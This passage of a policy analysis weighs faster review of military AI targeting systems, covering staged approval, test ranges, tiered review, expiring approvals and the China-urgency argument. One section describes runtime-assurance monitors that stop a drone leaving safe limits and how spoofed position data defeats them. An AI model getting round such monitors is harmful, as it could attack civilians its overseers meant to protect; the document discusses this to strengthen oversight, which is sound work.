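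The formula also treats one soldier saved as offsetting one civilian killed. The law of war prohibits the use of an indiscriminate weapon even if it would save more lives than it took. Legal review should therefore come before the calculation, even for a country under attack.

### Ways to review faster or in stages

The best checks to cut are those that take a long time and prevent few deaths. Approval can be quick. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine has been approving two to three new drone models a day this year, though its published rules do not require testing for recognition errors.

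Getting permission to connect to US military networks is slow and reveals little about targeting errors. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which none reported getting this permission in under six months. They propose quick provisional security approval for models that change often, along with a separate test of what the model can do, which nobody could relax. The proposal would remove a good deal of delay, even though Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

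Other proposals try to get equipment to troops sooner while keeping most of the protection of a full review. Armed forces have tried some of them, though seldom on AI that selects targets.

| Proposal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Approval for limited areas or targets | Yes, for self-driving cars; there is little public evidence for AI weapons |
| Testing during production | Yes, for MRAP trucks and Replicator drones |
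| Permanent test ranges and datasets | Partly; Ukraine has validation images but does not require companies to pass a test on them |
| Levels of review that depend on risk | The Pentagon has not adopted the three-level plan described below |
| Approvals or waivers that expire | Partly; NSPM-11 limits some contract exceptions to a year |
| Mandatory review after fielding | Yes, for US urgent purchases and Ukraine's combat trials |

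#### Limited approval

Makers of self-driving cars specify which roads, weather and speeds a car may handle on its own, then test it in those conditions. Richard and colleagues would similarly approve a military AI agent for one stated role. They acknowledge that this is harder in war, because an enemy deliberately creates conditions that testers did not foresee.

A limit is more reliable if software enforces it. Software could block the search-mode drone from attacking anything outside an area that scouts had found empty of civilians. A guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends certifying systems for particular tasks and using "runtime assurance", in which a monitor steps in if the system leaves its safe limits. But the monitor needs correct information. If the enemy feeds the drone a false position, the drone may attack a village that it wrongly places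 inside the permitted area.

#### Testing during production and use

GAO (2025) told Congress that delivering complex weapons quickly requires repeated rounds of development and testing. It recommended that testers help plan each purchase from the start. The Pentagon agreed but had not changed its policies by March 2026, according to GAO. Involving testers early takes little time, and a tester who sees the contract before anyone signs it can insist that the company provide its data.

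Schmidt and Guertin propose sending small updates to frontline units, which would try them alongside proven equipment in a "controlled and reversible way". If the new software performs badly, a unit can reload the previous version. Such trials therefore suit reconnaissance drones, but are less suitable for attack drones, because the unit may discover a fault when a drone hits the wrong target.

Shanahan suggested training soldiers to test AI in their own units, so that an update would not have to go back to a central facility in the middle of a war. These testers would wear a special patch, like Top Gun graduates. He presented this as an idea that still had to be thought through. The testers would need some protection from commanders who want the update immediately.

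#### Test ranges and data

A two-week test is possible only if someone has already prepared the range and labeled the pictures. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit was still looking for such places, because most companies had no access to realistic test sites. Congress authorized an AI testing environment and a team to evaluate models in its 2025 defense act. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had set up neither by August 2026, although both deadlines had passed.

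The Pentagon also needs to decide what counts as passing. Its general testing policy already calls for automated data collection and reusable test tools, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). But the core rules include little on how much an AI system's performance may vary or in which conditions it must work, and leave most of this to supplementary guidance. A program could test its recognition model every night without having decided how many tractors the model can misidentify and still pass.

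Shared test sets would help set such a standard. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making them a formal part of Pentagon testing, and CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* asks universities and companies to help build a collection of military cases. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has already run a similar test, comparing Maven with human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to repeat such comparisons for each new version.

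Testers must run the version of a model that troops will use. The best recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). A drone maker that submitted results from a powerful office computer could make its product look much safer than it is.

#### Levels of review

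Courtney proposes three levels of review for US military AI. Office software would get an automated check within 72 hours. Programs that support a mission, such as logistics software, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and targeting software would need a full safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence.

Under this plan, a chatbot that drafts emails would no longer be reviewed like a weapon, but officials would disagree about the boundaries between levels. Courtney puts aids for intelligence analysis in the middle level and targeting in the highest. A language model that summarizes files on possible targets could belong in either, and a program in a hurry would choose the 15-day review. The plan would be safer if the tester, not the program, chose the level.

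#### Expiry dates and later reviews

An AI agent with a memory can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody updates it. Richard and colleagues therefore want approvals to lapse after a set time, or when the model, its partner programs or its behavior changes. To detect a change in behavior, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it some of the inputs the fielded version receives, and compare the answers.

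Nobody has established how large a difference should trigger a new review. Many of the methods that Richard and colleagues discuss come from preliminary papers and remain unvalidated in military command. A fixed expiry date is cruder but easier to enforce. It achieves little if officials can renew the approval without new evidence, as the unlimited renewals under the US urgent-needs rules show.

Courtney would add joint test reviews every three months for the Pentagon's priority AI projects, and a yearly update of the safety case for all fielded AI. Quarterly reviews are too infrequent to keep up with a recognition model that developers retrain every night, but frequent enough to find out whether anyone has been testing the nightly versions.

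### Whether competition with China is urgent enough

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth asks officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The best argument for this is that a war with China might leave no time to catch up. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that mass-producing autonomous drones would require non-Chinese parts that do not yet exist. The armed forces would also have to change their doctrine, training and supply lines, which takes years even with unlimited money.

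Early fielding might also prevent a war, which the formula leaves out. Suppose having the drone four months sooner reduced the chance of war by one in a thousand, and the war would kill 50,000 people. This would prevent 50 deaths on average, more than the 16 its faults would cause. But nobody can measure how one more drone model would affect a decision in Beijing about going to war. Fielding it untested could also make war more likely, and raising the chance by one in a thousand would cancel the benefit. Steckler warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could lower the threshold for conflict.

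Shanahan called it "risky" to field AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, because the military would then discover the AI's faults in battle. Steckler agrees about the need for speed, but wants the Pentagon to modernize testing rather than eliminate it. He expects that a total war would streamline reviews anyway. The Pentagon therefore does not have to abandon reviews now to move quickly later, but it does have to build the factories and test ranges in advance.

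The speed of adaptation in Ukraine also weakens the case for rushing in peacetime. Kazocins warned NATO countries against stockpiling today's best Ukrainian drones, because the software and communications may stop working against the enemy within six or eight weeks. If that is right, a drone the Pentagon rushes into service in 2026 may be of little use in 2030. The ability to design, test and update drones quickly would stay useful longer.

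A specific warning of war can justify fielding without review. In the invented peacetime example, leaving aside any effect on the chance of war, fielding without review becomes the better choice only if the chance of war within the next four months exceeds about 28 percent. A government that sees an invasion fleet assembling might reasonably put the chance above that. A rivalry that could last for decades does not justify such a high estimate for any particular four months.

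Dropping checks may not save much time. The Pentagon's priority AI projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July 2026, six months after Hegseth created a board that could waive the department's internal testing rules. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed that deadline and found shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testers, which waiving rules would not fix.
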